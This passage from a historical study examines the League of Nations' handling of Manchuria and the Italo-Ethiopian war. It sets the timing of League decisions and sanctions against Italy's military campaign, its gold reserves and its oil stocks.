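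The creation of Manchukuo made the request much harder to grant. As the army took each city, Japanese officials and their Chinese partners reorganised its administration. On 18 February 1932, while the commission was still on its way to Tokyo, a committee under Japanese control declared independence. The commissioners heard of the new state while in Kyoto. On 9 March its founders installed Pu-yi, the last emperor of China, as its head. The new government depended on Japanese troops, so withdrawing them would probably have brought it down.

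On 15 September, eleven days after the commission finished its report but before the League published it, Japan formally recognised Manchukuo. The two governments signed an agreement that allowed Japanese forces to remain there for their common defence. Japan regarded this as a treaty right to keep its army throughout Manchuria, well beyond the old railway zone.

The commission rejected the case for the new state. It found no genuine popular movement behind Manchukuo and proposed a self-governing Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, with a local police force as its only armed force. But it also advised against simply restoring the position of September 1931, since the old arrangements had produced the quarrel. This was a reasonable view of the region's future, but it meant that the League was now discussing a new constitution for Manchuria with a government it had originally asked only to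 move its troops.

Other governments mostly responded by withholding recognition. On 7 January 1932, four days after Chinchow fell, Stimson told China and Japan that the United States would not recognise any situation or treaty brought about in breach of the 1928 pact renouncing war. Britain declined to send a similar note. The League Assembly adopted the principle for its members on 11 March, ten days after the proclamation of Manchukuo. Non-recognition denied Japan a secure legal title, and governments could easily maintain it for years, but it did not make the Japanese army leave.

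Economic sanctions would have put more pressure on Japan. According to ibiblio's chronology for 1932, Britain and France feared bearing the military costs and did not want to impose sanctions without American support, while American officials doubted that sanctions would work without joint British and American naval action.

### From the report to the vote

On 12 February 1932, China asked the Council to refer the dispute to the Assembly. The Covenant gave the Assembly six months to report, but the Assembly extended the limit while it waited for Lytton's findings. The delay continued after the Lytton report appeared on 2 October. The Japanese Government (1932) dated its reply 18 November. The Council began its discussion on 21 November and the Assembly on 6 December.

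The members then disagreed about how to use the report. Smaller states, including Sweden, Ireland, Switzerland, Czechoslovakia and Spain, wanted a quick decision against Japan, while Britain and France tried to persuade Japan to make concessions, according to GPOS's *After the Enquiry*, part of an online exhibition about the crisis. Some British diplomats doubted the whole approach. Francis Lindley, the ambassador in Tokyo, thought that China should have made a deal with Japan quickly and that the League had applied its principles too rigidly, according to a dispatch quoted by Lojkó. An early deal might have saved time, but China would have had to negotiate while Japanese troops occupied its cities.

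A committee of nineteen governments spent the winter trying to reconcile the two sides. While it worked, Japanese troops captured Shanhaikwan, where the Great Wall meets the sea. According to Time's *The League World v Japan*, the War Office in Tokyo announced in February that it would step up its offensive against Jehol at about the time of the Assembly's vote.

On 24 February 1933, forty-two members of the Assembly voted to approve the findings, Japan voted against and Siam abstained. The Japanese delegation walked out. The Assembly again recommended that Japanese troops leave the areas outside the railway zone, but it still set no deadline, leaving the stages and time limits to negotiations between China and Japan. According to the Office of the Historian's *Resolution Adopted by the Assembly of the League of Nations* (1933), the Assembly also appointed an advisory committee "to follow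 the situation" and help members coordinate their actions.

Eight days later Japanese troops entered the capital of Jehol without opposition. On 27 March Japan gave the two years' notice that the Covenant required for leaving the League. By the time Japan's membership ended in March 1935, Ethiopia had already brought its dispute with Italy to the League.

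## Ethiopia, 1934–1936: the League's decisions set against the Italian campaign

The dispute began at Walwal, a group of wells between Ethiopia and Italian Somaliland. In November 1934 a commission of British and Ethiopian officials surveying the border with British Somaliland arrived there with a strong Ethiopian escort and found Italian colonial troops at the wells. The officials left but the escort stayed, and on 5 December the two forces fought. Ethiopia said a 1908 treaty put Walwal about 100 kilometres inside its territory, while Italy said the wells belonged to its colony. Nobody had marked that part of the frontier on the ground.

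### Ten months of warning

Ethiopia telegraphed the League on 14 December 1934, 293 days before the invasion, and on 3 January 1935 it asked for action under Article 11. When the Council met that month, Italy opposed any discussion because the two governments were still negotiating. Italy preferred the procedure in their 1928 treaty of friendship, conciliation and then arbitration, and Ethiopia agreed to a postponement. A committee of Council members later gave this account of the January meeting in a report included in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs.

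By 17 March Ethiopia had given up on direct talks. It asked for a full investigation under Article 15 and complained that Italy was continually sending troops and war material to East Africa. Italy replied that Article 15 did not cover a dispute that the parties had agreed to arbitrate, although neither side had yet named an arbitrator. The Council held an extraordinary session on 15 April and postponed the request until its ordinary session in May.

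Two days later the same Council condemned Germany's return to conscription and ordered a study of the economic measures that members could use against a state that repudiated its obligations. According to the League's yearbook, *The League from Year to Year* (1936), the committee responsible reported in July, and those planning the sanctions against Italy used its report in October. The League was therefore preparing for sanctions with Germany in mind while the dispute with Italy grew worse.

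In May the Council gave the arbitrators three months. They broke off in July because the Italian side would not let them hear arguments about who owned Walwal. The Council then ruled that ownership was outside their remit, and they resumed on 20 August. On 3 September, 272 days after the clash, they unanimously found neither government responsible for it. By then the finding had no bearing on whether Italy would invade. The next day Italy presented a memorandum of much wider complaints, including slavery, arms smuggling and frontier raids, and its delegate told the Council that Italy could no longer discuss matters with Ethiopia as an equal.

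All this time Italy was openly preparing for war. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* describes how Emilio De Bono, who became high commissioner of Eritrea in January 1935, greatly enlarged the harbour at Massawa, widened the road inland and built airfields. In May Ethiopia asked Italy to stop sending troops, and the Italian delegate answered that no one had the right to comment on the defence of Italy's colonies. In June Ethiopia asked for neutral observers on the frontier, but the Council sent none.

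Detection took no time in Ethiopia, whereas in Manchuria it had at least given governments an excuse to wait. The wait harmed Ethiopia. Its delegate told the League that for several months it had been unable to buy arms because other states wished to stay neutral. Ethiopia had also pulled its troops back thirty kilometres from the frontier and put off general mobilisation until an attack seemed certain, to show that it wanted peace.

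### From invasion to sanctions in 46 days

This table counts days from 3 October 1935.

| Day | Date | Italy | The League |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 October 1935 | Troops invade from Eritrea | |
| 3 | 6 October | Troops take Adowa | |
| 4 | 7 October | | Council members find Italy in breach |
| 7 | 10 October | | Assembly members concur |
| 8 | 11 October | | Committee of Eighteen begins work; arms embargo adopted |
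| 11 | 14 October | | Financial measures adopted |
| 16 | 19 October | | Import ban and export embargo adopted |
| 30 | 2 November | | Members set a common starting date |
| 34 | 6 November | | Committee approves an oil embargo in principle |
| 36 | 8 November | Troops take Makalle | |
| 46 | 18 November | | Import ban and export embargo in force |
| 77 | 19 December | Troops pull back along the Takkaze river | |
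| 111 | 22 January 1936 | | Committee decides to appoint oil experts |
| 130 | 10 February | Offensive against the northern armies begins | |
| 180 | 31 March | Troops defeat the Emperor's army at Maychew | |
| 215 | 5 May | Troops enter Addis Ababa | |
| 275 | 4 July | | Members decide to end sanctions |
| 286 | 15 July | | Sanctions end |

The Council took four days to reach the kind of verdict that had taken the League 525 days over Manchuria, partly because Italy supplied the evidence. On 5 October the Council appointed six of its members to establish the facts. They did not have to send anyone to Africa because they could rely largely on communiqués in which Italy proudly reported crossing the frontier and bombing Adowa.

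On 7 October Pompeo Aloisi, the Italian delegate, asked for a delay until the next morning to consult Rome. The president refused, saying that courtesy to a colleague could not take precedence over "a primary duty". By 11 October, fifty of the fifty-four states present at the Assembly had accepted the Council's finding. Italy, Austria and Hungary dissented, and Albania, an Italian ally, refused to support sanctions. The Ethiopian delegate warned the Assembly that any delay would reduce or destroy the effect of the measures.

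The Co-ordination Committee met on 11 October and created the smaller Committee of Eighteen, which at first had sixteen members. Anthony Eden, the British delegate, wanted the smaller committee to report back that evening with any measures that members could adopt at once, and members adopted the arms embargo the same day. They had all five of their proposals by 19 October.

| Proposal | Adopted | What it restricted | When it was to apply |
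|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11 October | Sales of weapons, ammunition, warships and military aircraft to Italy; members also had to lift any bans on arms for Ethiopia | Immediately |
| II | 14 October | Loans, bank credit and share issues for the Italian government and for people and companies in Italian territory | In full by 31 October |
| III | 19 October | Imports of all Italian goods except gold and silver | 18 November |
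| IV | 19 October | Exports to Italy of transport animals, rubber, tin, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron and several metals used in making steel | 18 November |
| V | 19 October | Nothing; members promised to buy more from countries that lost trade with Italy | No fixed date |

The members took twelve days to turn their finding into these proposals, but the trade measures took effect thirty days later. Governments had until 28 October to say when they could be ready, and they answered promptly. The Ashburton Guardian's *Nations and Sanctions* (1935) reported at the start of November that 47 had agreed to the financial measures and 46 to the ban on Italian goods. On 2 November the Co-ordination Committee chose 18 November as the starting date, according to Papers Past's *Decision at Geneva*.

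Sixteen of the thirty days came after governments had answered and agreed on a date. The members wanted to start together, because a country that stopped buying Italian goods early would bear the cost alone while others continued to trade. The concern was reasonable, but the countries that were ready first had to wait for the rest, and Italian exporters knew two weeks ahead exactly when they would lose their customers.

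### How national laws lagged

Canada needed no new law, because an act of 1919 already allowed its government to issue orders to carry out the peace treaties, which included the Covenant. The government issued its order on the trade measures on 15 November, and the customs service applied it on the 18th. But even Canada did not ban arms exports until 31 October, twenty days after the Co-ordination Committee had asked for an immediate ban. Until mid-November, it relied on its banks to voluntarily stop lending.

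Countries that needed a vote in parliament took longer. At the end of January 1936, 119 days after the invasion and 73 days after the main sanctions began, a committee of experts met in Geneva to examine the replies that governments had sent. These are the committee's totals.

| Measure | Governments accepting | Governments reporting it in force |
|---|---|---|
| Arms embargo | 52 | 50 |
| Financial measures | 52 | 48 |
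| Ban on Italian goods | 50 | 44 |
| Embargo on exports to Italy | 51 | 47 |

Argentina had a seat on the Committee of Eighteen, yet its ban on Italian goods was still a draft bill. Uruguay's parliament was considering the same ban and the financial measures, and Nicaragua's was considering both trade measures. Venezuela had not decided on either trade measure. Panama had already dealt with arms and promised to take the necessary steps on the other measures. Peru had passed its laws, but its import ban would apply only to goods that left Italy after 20 February.

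Customs officers also had trouble applying the ban on Italian goods. It covered goods that had been processed in other countries, unless at least a quarter of their value came from that processing. The experts thought this share was too small to judge reliably at a port and that a higher threshold, such as half, would be easier to apply. France and Spain were still negotiating over how to apply the measures in their zones of Morocco.

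These gaps probably had little effect on the outcome. The experts noted that the countries that had not sent the texts of their laws were all far from Geneva, and most of the large European members had every measure in force. Switzerland and Austria did more to weaken the ban, because both bordered Italy and declined to stop importing its goods. Faster lawmaking would not have changed their decision.

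### The Italian advance, its stall and its sudden success

Within days, De Bono's troops took Adowa, where Ethiopia had defeated an Italian army in 1896, and they reached Makalle in early November. Then the advance stopped. The Spectator (1936) explained that De Bono had moved south on a narrow front, which left a long flank open to attack. An attempt to threaten the railway from the north-east had failed in the desert. In the south, General Rodolfo Graziani had begun well but had hardly moved for weeks.

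In November Mussolini replaced De Bono with Marshal Pietro Badoglio, who at first did no better. *The Italian-Ethiopian Dispute and the League of Nations* (1937) lists an Ethiopian victory on 12 November, an Italian withdrawal along the Takkaze river on 19 December and another Ethiopian victory in the Tembien region in late January. On 30 December Mussolini said that every war, and a colonial war especially, "has its indispensable pauses". In mid-January a writer in The Spectator was impressed that the Ethiopians had captured light tanks, perhaps as many as twenty. By then sanctions had been in force for sixty days and the Italian army seemed stuck.

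Badoglio used the pause to build up his forces, and after 10 February the war turned quickly in Italy's favour. By early March his troops had broken three Ethiopian armies in the north, about 150,000 men by Ristuccia's estimate. The Italians had far more artillery and aircraft, and they dropped poison gas from the air. The Emperor, Haile Selassie, then led the last large force and lost at Maychew on 31 March. Guerrilla attacks slowed the Italians only a little, and they reached Addis Ababa 35 days later. Graziani's southern army contributed little. According to HistoryNet, it did not resume its advance until 18 April.

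The capital fell 169 days after the main sanctions began. Italy made little progress in the first 84 days and won the war in the next 85. A government that judged the campaign by its pace in January would have thought it had plenty of time.

### Why a longer war seemed likely

Many people had expected the war to last for years. Papers Past's *The Latest*, a report from the first days of the invasion, says that most military writers predicted two or three years and some foreign experts more, although one explorer predicted six weeks. In an article quoted in a report held by Papers Past, Major-General A. C. Temperley, a British military representative at the League, recalled that the Italian General Staff had reportedly warned Mussolini that it might take three years to reach Addis Ababa and three more to subdue the country.

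These estimates rested mainly on roads and rain. Ethiopia had few roads that could carry lorries, so the invaders would have to build their own through the mountains and guard them against raids. Papers Past's *War Sidelights* predicted that an army building its supply roads as it advanced would need years to reach the capital from the north. Heavy rain would also stop most operations from about May until the autumn. Temperley asked how far the Italians would get before the rains at their "leisurely rate".

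A war that lasted into a second dry season would have given the League's sanctions more time to work. If the Italians had not reached the capital before the rains, they probably could not have resumed their advance until October 1936. By 3 October 1936 the main sanctions would have been in force for 320 days, nearly twice the 169 days they had before the capital fell. In a two-year war they would have had 685 days, and the 46 days spent preparing them would have seemed unimportant.

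The historian George Baer holds in *Sanctions and Security* (1973) that League members thought limited sanctions had a fair chance of success because they expected economic and financial pressure to make Italy willing to negotiate over time. Political events and the collapse of Ethiopian resistance then upset the timetable.

Most forecasters were right about the mountains and the rain, but they overestimated how long the Ethiopian armies could hold together against modern weapons. Some observers saw this danger. The Spectator's article warned that resistance might "suddenly melt away" if the soldiers ran out of food, but still predicted that Badoglio would concentrate on the south and that the war would probably continue into another season. The article appeared less than four weeks before the offensive that destroyed the northern armies.

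The forecasts also gave governments a respectable reason to choose slow measures. If the conquest was going to take two or three years, a trade embargo could work without anyone risking a naval war. The forecasts were three to five times too long, and no one in Geneva had arranged for stronger measures to follow automatically if the Italians advanced faster than expected.

### Whether the League was slow or its members unwilling

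One explanation of the failure is that the League had to consult more than fifty governments before it could act. The other is that there was enough time, but Britain and France decided not to use it. The table helps test these explanations by dividing the 339 days from Ethiopia's first telegram to the main sanctions into days the procedure required and days governments could have saved.

| Period | Days | What took the time | Kind of delay |
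|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December – 19 January | 36 | Waiting for the Council to meet and postpone the case | Procedural, then agreed by both parties |
| 19 January – 17 March | 57 | Direct talks | Agreed by both parties |
| 17 March – 4 September | 171 | Arbitration, while Ethiopia's Article 15 request waited | Mostly chosen |
| 4 September – 3 October | 29 | Last attempt at mediation | Partly chosen |
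| 3 – 7 October | 4 | Finding that Italy was in breach | Procedural |
| 7 – 19 October | 12 | Drafting the sanctions | Procedural |
| 19 October – 2 November | 14 | Collecting replies from governments | Procedural |
| 2 – 18 November | 16 | Waiting for the common starting date | Partly chosen |

After the invasion, the League and its members acted fairly quickly. If members had drafted the proposals and passed the laws in advance, they could have saved at most 46 days. Sanctions would then have had up to 215 days to work, about a quarter more than they did. The extra time could have been decisive only if Italy had been close to giving in by May, which depends on how quickly it was running out of money and supplies.

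Procedure is a better explanation for the period before the invasion, because Italy repeatedly used the arbitration clause to keep the dispute off the Council's agenda. But the Council did not have to accept this. In late September it decided that Article 15 had applied since 4 September, when Italy submitted its memorandum. It could have applied the article from 17 March, when Ethiopia first asked, and its six months to report would then have ended on 17 September, sixteen days before the invasion.

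An earlier report would have given members a reason to threaten sanctions publicly while Italy was still shipping its army through the Suez Canal, and time to get the laws ready. Sanctions themselves could not have started earlier, because Article 16 applied only once a member had gone to war. Those 171 days were therefore mainly a lost chance to deter Italy, and using them would have done less to speed up enforcement after the invasion started.

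British government records show that much of this waiting was deliberate. Smith (1977), in *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, uses cabinet and Foreign Office papers opened to researchers in 1967. He finds that the cabinet put off taking the lead at Geneva for as long as it could and so lost the best opportunities to dissuade Mussolini. Britain's response was largely passive until Samuel Hoare became foreign secretary, some six months after Walwal. Britain wanted to keep Italy as a partner against Germany, and the cabinet hoped that Mussolini would accept a modest gain and stop short of war.

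Not all of the British delay was policy chosen by ministers. Smith cites an article by James Robertson which argues that the way the Foreign Office was organised made it slow to consider the crisis. This cause is still quite different from the League's voting rules.

After the war began, the clearest case of deliberate delay concerned oil. On 6 November the Committee of Eighteen approved a proposal to add oil, coal, iron and steel to the export embargo "as soon as the conditions necessary" for an effective ban existed. It had settled the wording in a couple of days, including an exception for about 1,600 wagons a year of Yugoslav brown coal, which households near the Italian border used for heating. The Swiss delegate said that the text was only a statement of principle and that members would have time to think. The committee did not decide to ask experts whether an oil embargo would work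 until 22 January, 77 days later.

Meanwhile, Hoare and Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, were drafting a compromise peace in Paris that would have made an oil embargo unnecessary. TWL Ethiopia's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* describes how the plan leaked to the French press in December, and the British public rejected it.

The League's yearbook records that members had also tacitly set aside any military operations from the start and decided not to break off diplomatic relations. Closing the Suez Canal to Italian ships would have affected the army in Africa much sooner than Italy's loss of export income would, but Italy might have treated it as an act of war. Smith finds that the cabinet refused any step likely to bring British and Italian forces into conflict in the Mediterranean.

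In the master's thesis *An Infinite Scorn*, Farrell (2025) takes the second explanation furthest and argues that Britain and France could have made Italy back down but lacked the will. In Farrell's account, they failed both to enforce the Covenant and to keep Italy's friendship because they tried to do both at once. France cared more about the friendship and Britain more about the League.

Smith disagrees with the usual charge that Britain was timid. Britain did eventually take the lead, with Hoare's speech to the Assembly on 11 September and Eden's work in the committees, and without that lead the League would probably have imposed no sanctions. The cabinet also had reason to be cautious. It feared that Italy might attack the British fleet in a "mad dog" act, and it learned that the fifty governments that voted with Britain at Geneva would not promise their own forces. Britain could therefore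 close the Suez Canal only if it was prepared to fight largely alone.

Even with this objection, the evidence suggests that the delay came more from unwilling governments than from slow procedures. Under the same procedures, the League reached a finding in four days and a set of sanctions in sixteen when Britain and France wanted them, but did almost nothing between March and September 1935, when the two governments were hoping for a settlement. Their unwillingness needs some qualification, though, because governments overestimated how much time they had. In November 1935 a minister could believe that waiting a few months to see whether mild sanctions worked would do little harm.

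A correct forecast might not have changed the decision. By early March 1936 Ethiopia's northern armies were clearly collapsing, but League members added no measure that could stop the Italian advance. German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland on 7 March, which gave Britain and France a more urgent danger nearer home and another reason not to provoke Italy. On 4 July, two months after the fall of Addis Ababa, the League's members decided to lift the sanctions.

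## How quickly sanctions weakened Italy, and whether oil would have been quicker

Italy mined little coal, produced almost no oil, and imported all its cotton and rubber. It paid for its imports partly with foreign currency earned from exports. When League members stopped buying Italian goods on 18 November 1935, they expected that currency to run short. They had also banned loans to Italy, so the government would have to pay for more of its imports in gold. Once the gold ran out, factories would lack materials, the army would lack supplies, and Mussolini would have to negotiate or end the war.

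Members also refused to sell Italy certain materials, but not oil, coal or steel, which countries outside the League could supply. They did ban sales of aluminium, but Winston Churchill later pointed out that this was almost the only metal Italy produced more of than it needed (quoted in TWL Ethiopia, *League of Nations Sanctions*). The sanctions therefore put pressure on Italy mainly by draining its gold.

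An oil embargo would have deprived Italy of the fuel itself, however much gold it had. But Italy had stored oil too, and under either measure it could carry on until the stock was gone. The time this takes is

stock ÷ (daily use − daily replacement).

A country with enough fuel for 100 days lasts 100 days if all deliveries stop and 200 days if half of them continue. If half continue and it also halves its consumption, the stock never runs out. An embargo can therefore cut off much of a country's supply and still fail to stop the country within a seven-month war.

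### The fall in the gold reserve

The table shows the gold holdings of the Bank of Italy, the country's central bank, in billions of lire. The figures come from The Economist's *Italy. Dwindling gold reserves* (1936), except those for October 1935 and August 1936, which come from *League of Nations Sanctions*.

| Date | Gold | Gold and foreign assets |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1934 | 5.81 | 5.88 |
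| 30 September 1935 | 4.25 | 4.64 |
| 20 October 1935 | 3.9 | |
| 31 December 1935 | 3.03 | 3.39 |
| August 1936 | 2.2 | |

By 20 October 1935 Italy's gold reserves had already fallen by a third, from 5.8 to 3.9 billion lire. The main sanctions did not begin until 29 days later, so they cannot explain this loss.

The reserve had begun to shrink long before sanctions. It fell from 12.5 billion lire at the end of 1927 to less than 6 billion in December 1934, according to The Economist's *Italy. Foreign investments and the gold reserves* (1935). *Financing the Fascist Wars* (Astore, Perugini and Santoro, 2026) describes how Italian exports suffered after Britain and the United States left the gold standard and their currencies fell against the lira. In the second half of 1934 alone, the Bank lost 620 million lire. That December the government gave a state institute a monopoly on all dealings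 in foreign currency, and in February 1935 it required a licence for every import. Preparing for the war then added further costs.

Di Quirico (2023), in *The 1935 Italian Currency Crisis*, attributes the crisis to both the growing payments deficit and the League's sanctions. Italy lost about 6.5 million lire of gold a day from the end of 1934 to 20 October 1935, and about 12 million a day from then until the end of the year. But Italy was now fighting a war and rushing to buy supplies as well as losing export markets, so sanctions caused only part of the increase, and it is difficult to tell how much.

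Italy's earlier troubles helped the League by leaving the reserve low when the sanctions began, but they also hindered it, because the government had already had almost a year to learn how to ration foreign currency.

### When the money would have run out

Between 30 September and 31 December 1935, the Bank of Italy's gold and foreign assets fell by 1,249 million lire, or 13.6 million a day, to 3,395 million. At that pace, they would have lasted roughly another 250 days, until about 6 September 1936. The Italian army entered Addis Ababa on 5 May, about four months earlier.

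Italy would have had to lose about 27 million lire a day from the start of the year, twice its actual pace, to exhaust the reserve by 5 May. Even if sanctions had started on the day of the invasion, 46 days earlier, and the reserve had run out 46 days sooner as a result, it would still have lasted until 22 July.

Mussolini might have given in before the gold ran out. If he had been unwilling to let the reserve fall below 1 billion lire, he would have reached that point on 24 June, still 50 days too late. He was also freer to spend it all than he had been before the war. Astore and colleagues note that the government suspended the Bank's reserve rule in December 1935, so the Bank no longer had to keep gold to support the currency. The rule had required reserves worth at least 40 per cent of the Bank's notes and other liabilities payable on demand. At the end of 1935 its notes alone would have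 required about 6.2 billion lire, nearly twice what it had.

The September date is probably too early, because the Bank's figures left out a second reserve. The state had made Italians sell it their foreign securities, and in December it began a campaign, led by the queen, for women to give up their gold wedding rings. The governor of the Bank called these resources a "big special reserve" but did not give its size. The Economist inferred that it held several billion lire. With just 2 billion more, Italy could have kept spending its reserves at the same pace until 31 January 1937.

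The table compares these dates with two other estimates. In October 1935 the Financial News, a London newspaper, estimated that Italy's gold and foreign credits would last fifteen months if other countries kept selling to it, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Efficacy of Trade Ban* (1935). *Collective failure*, by the historian Bruce Strang (2024), finds that the boycott of Italian goods would have taken roughly a year to exhaust the country's foreign currency and force it to abandon the campaign.

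| Estimate | When the money runs out | Days after 5 May 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's reserve at the late-1935 pace | 6 September 1936 | 124 |
| Strang, counting a year from 18 November 1935 | 18 November 1936 | 197 |
| Financial News, counting from 14 October 1935 | 14 January 1937 | 254 |
| Bank's reserve plus 2 billion lire | 31 January 1937 | 271 |

The estimates differ by almost five months, but all of them fall at least four months after the capital did.

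Some people expected a quicker result. In the week ending 20 December 1935, the Bank of France's gold stock rose by more than £5 million, most of it from Italy. The Evening Post's *In Sore Straits* (1935) reported this and also that Italy had tried to buy Romanian oil, offering to pay one-third in gold, one-third in goods and the rest after the war. Romania insisted on cash. French opposition newspapers concluded that Italy would soon have to stop fighting. At 60 lire to the pound, the gold shipment was worth about 300 million lire. If Italy had lost that much every week, its published reserve would have run out in March, but its average weekly loss that autumn was about a third of that amount.

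The drain slowed in 1936. From the end of December to August, the Bank's gold fell by only about 0.8 billion lire, or 3 to 4 million a day. This figure could understate the real loss, because the state may have spent some of its special reserve first, but Italy was also importing much less. *End of Sanctions* records that in July 1936 the president of the Co-ordination Committee told members Italy had lost an estimated half of its gold during the sanctions. The Bank's own figures suggest a loss of about two-fifths.

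Italy devalued the lira by 41 per cent that October, almost three months after the sanctions had ended. In March 1937 the Bank published its reserve for the first time in over a year. The Spectator's *Italy's Gold Reserves* (1937) converted the figures into pounds and found a fall from £56 million to £43 million since the end of 1935. It described the fall as surprisingly small and suggested that the state's seizure of private holdings might explain why.

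### What gave Italy more time

Italian companies also had stocks of metals and fuel. Felice Guarneri, the official in charge of foreign trade and currency, wrote in his memoirs that these would last industry about six months at its existing pace of work, and longer if it returned to a forty-hour week. Six months from 18 November ended on 18 May, thirteen days after the capital fell. So even if members had stopped selling Italy any industrial materials on 18 November, its factories could have kept working until the war was over.

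Italy had begun stockpiling well before the crisis. Ristuccia, who cites Guarneri's estimate, also found records in the Italian state archives of a large coal storage programme that began in early 1934. By November 1935 the state railways alone had 2.9 million tonnes, more than two months' supply for the whole country.

The government reduced consumption at the same time. On 30 August 1935, five weeks before the invasion, Mussolini banned the construction of new buildings, which saved the coal that brickworks, cement factories and glass factories would have burned. An index of construction activity fell from 162 in 1935 to 92 in 1936. The state took control of coal, copper, nickel and tin imports in July and oil imports in October. It also raised fuel taxes sharply and kept the domestic price of oil high to discourage its use.

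Italy continued to receive goods from countries that did not apply the sanctions. Germany sent it 4.7 million tonnes of coal between November 1935 and June 1936. In December Germany's exports to Italy were about 50 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Austria's had roughly doubled. The League could reduce this trade only by persuading non-members, or members that had refused to take part, to give up profitable business.

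These measures hurt Italy's economy. According to a report in Papers Past, Italy's wheat imports in January 1936 were only 30 per cent of normal, and wool had practically stopped arriving. Calabretta's master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Economic Sanctions Imposed on Fascist Italy* (2023), compared changes in Italy's economy with changes in other countries over the same years. It found that imports and household consumption fell significantly, and that exports and probably industrial production also suffered. It found no significant effect on prices, unemployment or total output. The sanctions made Italians poorer but didn't cause a general collapse that might have forced the government to stop a war it was winning.

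### Why the League learned the results so late

On 20 October 1935 Italy stopped publishing economic and financial statistics, so the League could no longer follow Italy's gold or foreign trade from Italian figures. *Pressure on Italy* reports that Lord Cranborne, a British minister, told Parliament in February 1936 that the withheld statistics and the collection of wedding rings showed how badly Italy was doing. That was a reasonable guess, but a government can withhold figures even when its reserves are large.

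The League's experts instead had to estimate Italy's trade from the records of the countries that traded with it. Many countries' statistics were not detailed enough, so the experts spent much of their meeting in late January and early February 1936 drafting a questionnaire that asked for figures for November, December and January. In a report reprinted by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, they warned that this indirect method could not measure any country's trade exactly.

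The League published the results on 15 April, based on replies received by early April. The sanctions had then been in force for 149 days, and the Italian army entered Addis Ababa twenty days later. *Sanctions Policy* gives the totals in gold dollars so that figures in different currencies can be compared. In November 1935 the reporting countries exported 29.8 million to Italy, up from 23.6 million a year earlier, because Italy was buying ahead of the sanctions. In December they exported 21.4 million, down from 27.5 million a year earlier. Their purchases from Italy also rose in November, but by January these had fallen by almost half, from 17.6 million to under 10 million.

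The sanctions' own rules caused some of this delay. Members still accepted Italian goods that buyers had paid for before 19 October or that were already on their way. Total trade therefore fell gradually, to 79 per cent of normal in December and 55 per cent in February.

Even the steepest falls in trade were hard to interpret. Britain's exports to Italy from December 1935 to June 1936 were worth £482,000, 92 per cent less than the £6,181,000 of a year earlier. But a British minister warned Parliament that sanctions could not account for the whole drop, because Italy's payment difficulties and import controls had been reducing the trade before sanctions began (Hansard 1936).

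British newspapers nevertheless found the April figures encouraging. *More Acute*, a report from London on 16 April, reported an argument that critics of the sanctions would now have to admit they were wrong. The papers expected, probably rightly, that the pressure would keep growing as Italy used up the goods it had bought in advance. But the Emperor had lost his last large army on 31 March, and Italy needed only a few more weeks to finish the conquest.

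A government that plans to tighten sanctions if the first ones are too weak needs evidence that they are. Evidence of the sanctions' effect in January did not appear until mid-April. If League members had waited for it before adding a harsher measure, and had then needed another thirty days to put that measure into force, the measure would have started ten days after Addis Ababa fell.

### The oil experts' report

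In January 1936 the Committee of Eighteen decided to consult oil experts, who met in Geneva from 3 to 12 February. They came from eleven countries, and Venezuela sent an observer. They defined an embargo as effective if it would keep Italy from getting most of the oil it needed, leaving aside the embargo's financial and other consequences.

The experts estimated that Italy had 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes of oil products in stock at the end of 1935. It had bought about 3.8 million tonnes that year and used about 3.5 million, so it had probably added 300,000 to its usual stock of 400,000 to 500,000. Another 50,000 might have arrived in January. Italy was using about 290,000 tonnes a month, so these stocks would last two and a half to three months, and ships already at sea would bring about another half a month's supply. The experts therefore concluded that an embargo applied by every country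 would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective.

This table applies their estimate to three possible starting dates.

| Embargo begins | Fully effective | Compared with 5 May 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1935, with the main sanctions | 18 February – 4 March 1936 | 62–77 days before |
| 12 February 1936, the date of the report | 12–27 May | 7–22 days after |
| 2 March 1936, when Eden proposed an embargo | 2–17 June | 28–43 days after |

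Only the November embargo would have become fully effective before the capital fell. But the Italians would still have broken Ethiopia's three northern armies by early March, around the time the oil ran out. The November dates are also less certain than the others, because the experts were describing Italy's stocks in February, and Italy may have had less oil stored in the autumn.

The two later cases favor the League because they assume every government would have stopped its oil exports on the first day. With the same thirty-day wait as the main trade sanctions, an embargo adopted on 12 February would have become fully effective between 11 and 26 June. In practice, the British and French cabinets blocked Eden's proposal. On 6 April, 35 days after he made it, Eden told Parliament only that progress depended on the outcome of another committee's meeting (Hansard, 1936).

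A speaker in a Commons debate on the report, recorded in Hansard, thought the experts had underestimated Italy's endurance. He considered three and a half months "rather a short allowance" given how long Italy had had to accumulate oil, but he still wanted Britain to propose an embargo. The experts had also found few ways for Italy to replace oil. Alcohol and benzol, a fuel made from coal, could save about 100,000 tonnes of petrol a year, less than two weeks' total oil consumption, and explosives factories also needed both.

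### Why the United States mattered so much

The experts' estimate of three to three and a half months assumed that no country would sell Italy oil. League members controlled most of the large sources outside the United States, including Romania, Iran and Venezuela, but the United States was not a member and could export far more than Italy needed. The experts thought that if League members acted alone, Italy would only find oil "more difficult and expensive" to buy.

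They thought an embargo by League members would be effective without a complete American embargo, provided American companies sold Italy no more than they had before 1935. Between 1931 and 1934 the United States had supplied only 8.5 per cent of Italy's fuel oil and 9.4 per cent of its petrol, though nearly half of its lubricating oil.

But according to Strang, American oil shipments to Italy had already increased fivefold, and American neutrality law did not allow President Franklin Roosevelt to impose an embargo. Guarneri recalled that all the large oil companies operating in Italy had promised to continue deliveries on normal terms even if the League imposed one. Ristuccia doubts that the terms would have stayed normal, because the expectation of an embargo had helped raise Italian oil prices by about 40 per cent between June and November 1935. Higher prices would have hurt Italy, but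 they would also have given new suppliers a reason to sell to it.

The experts also considered stopping tankers from carrying oil to Italy. If American companies had kept selling, Italy's own fleet could have carried at least 1.75 million tonnes a year from the Gulf of Mexico, half of Italy's consumption. German and American ships could probably have carried the rest.

Italy's stocks would have lasted twice as long, or six to seven months, if the embargo had stopped only half of its oil. Had the embargo begun on 18 November 1935, the earliest plausible date, the stocks would have run out between 18 May and 18 June 1936, after the war had ended. Rationing would have made them last longer still.

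### Whether the army would have run out

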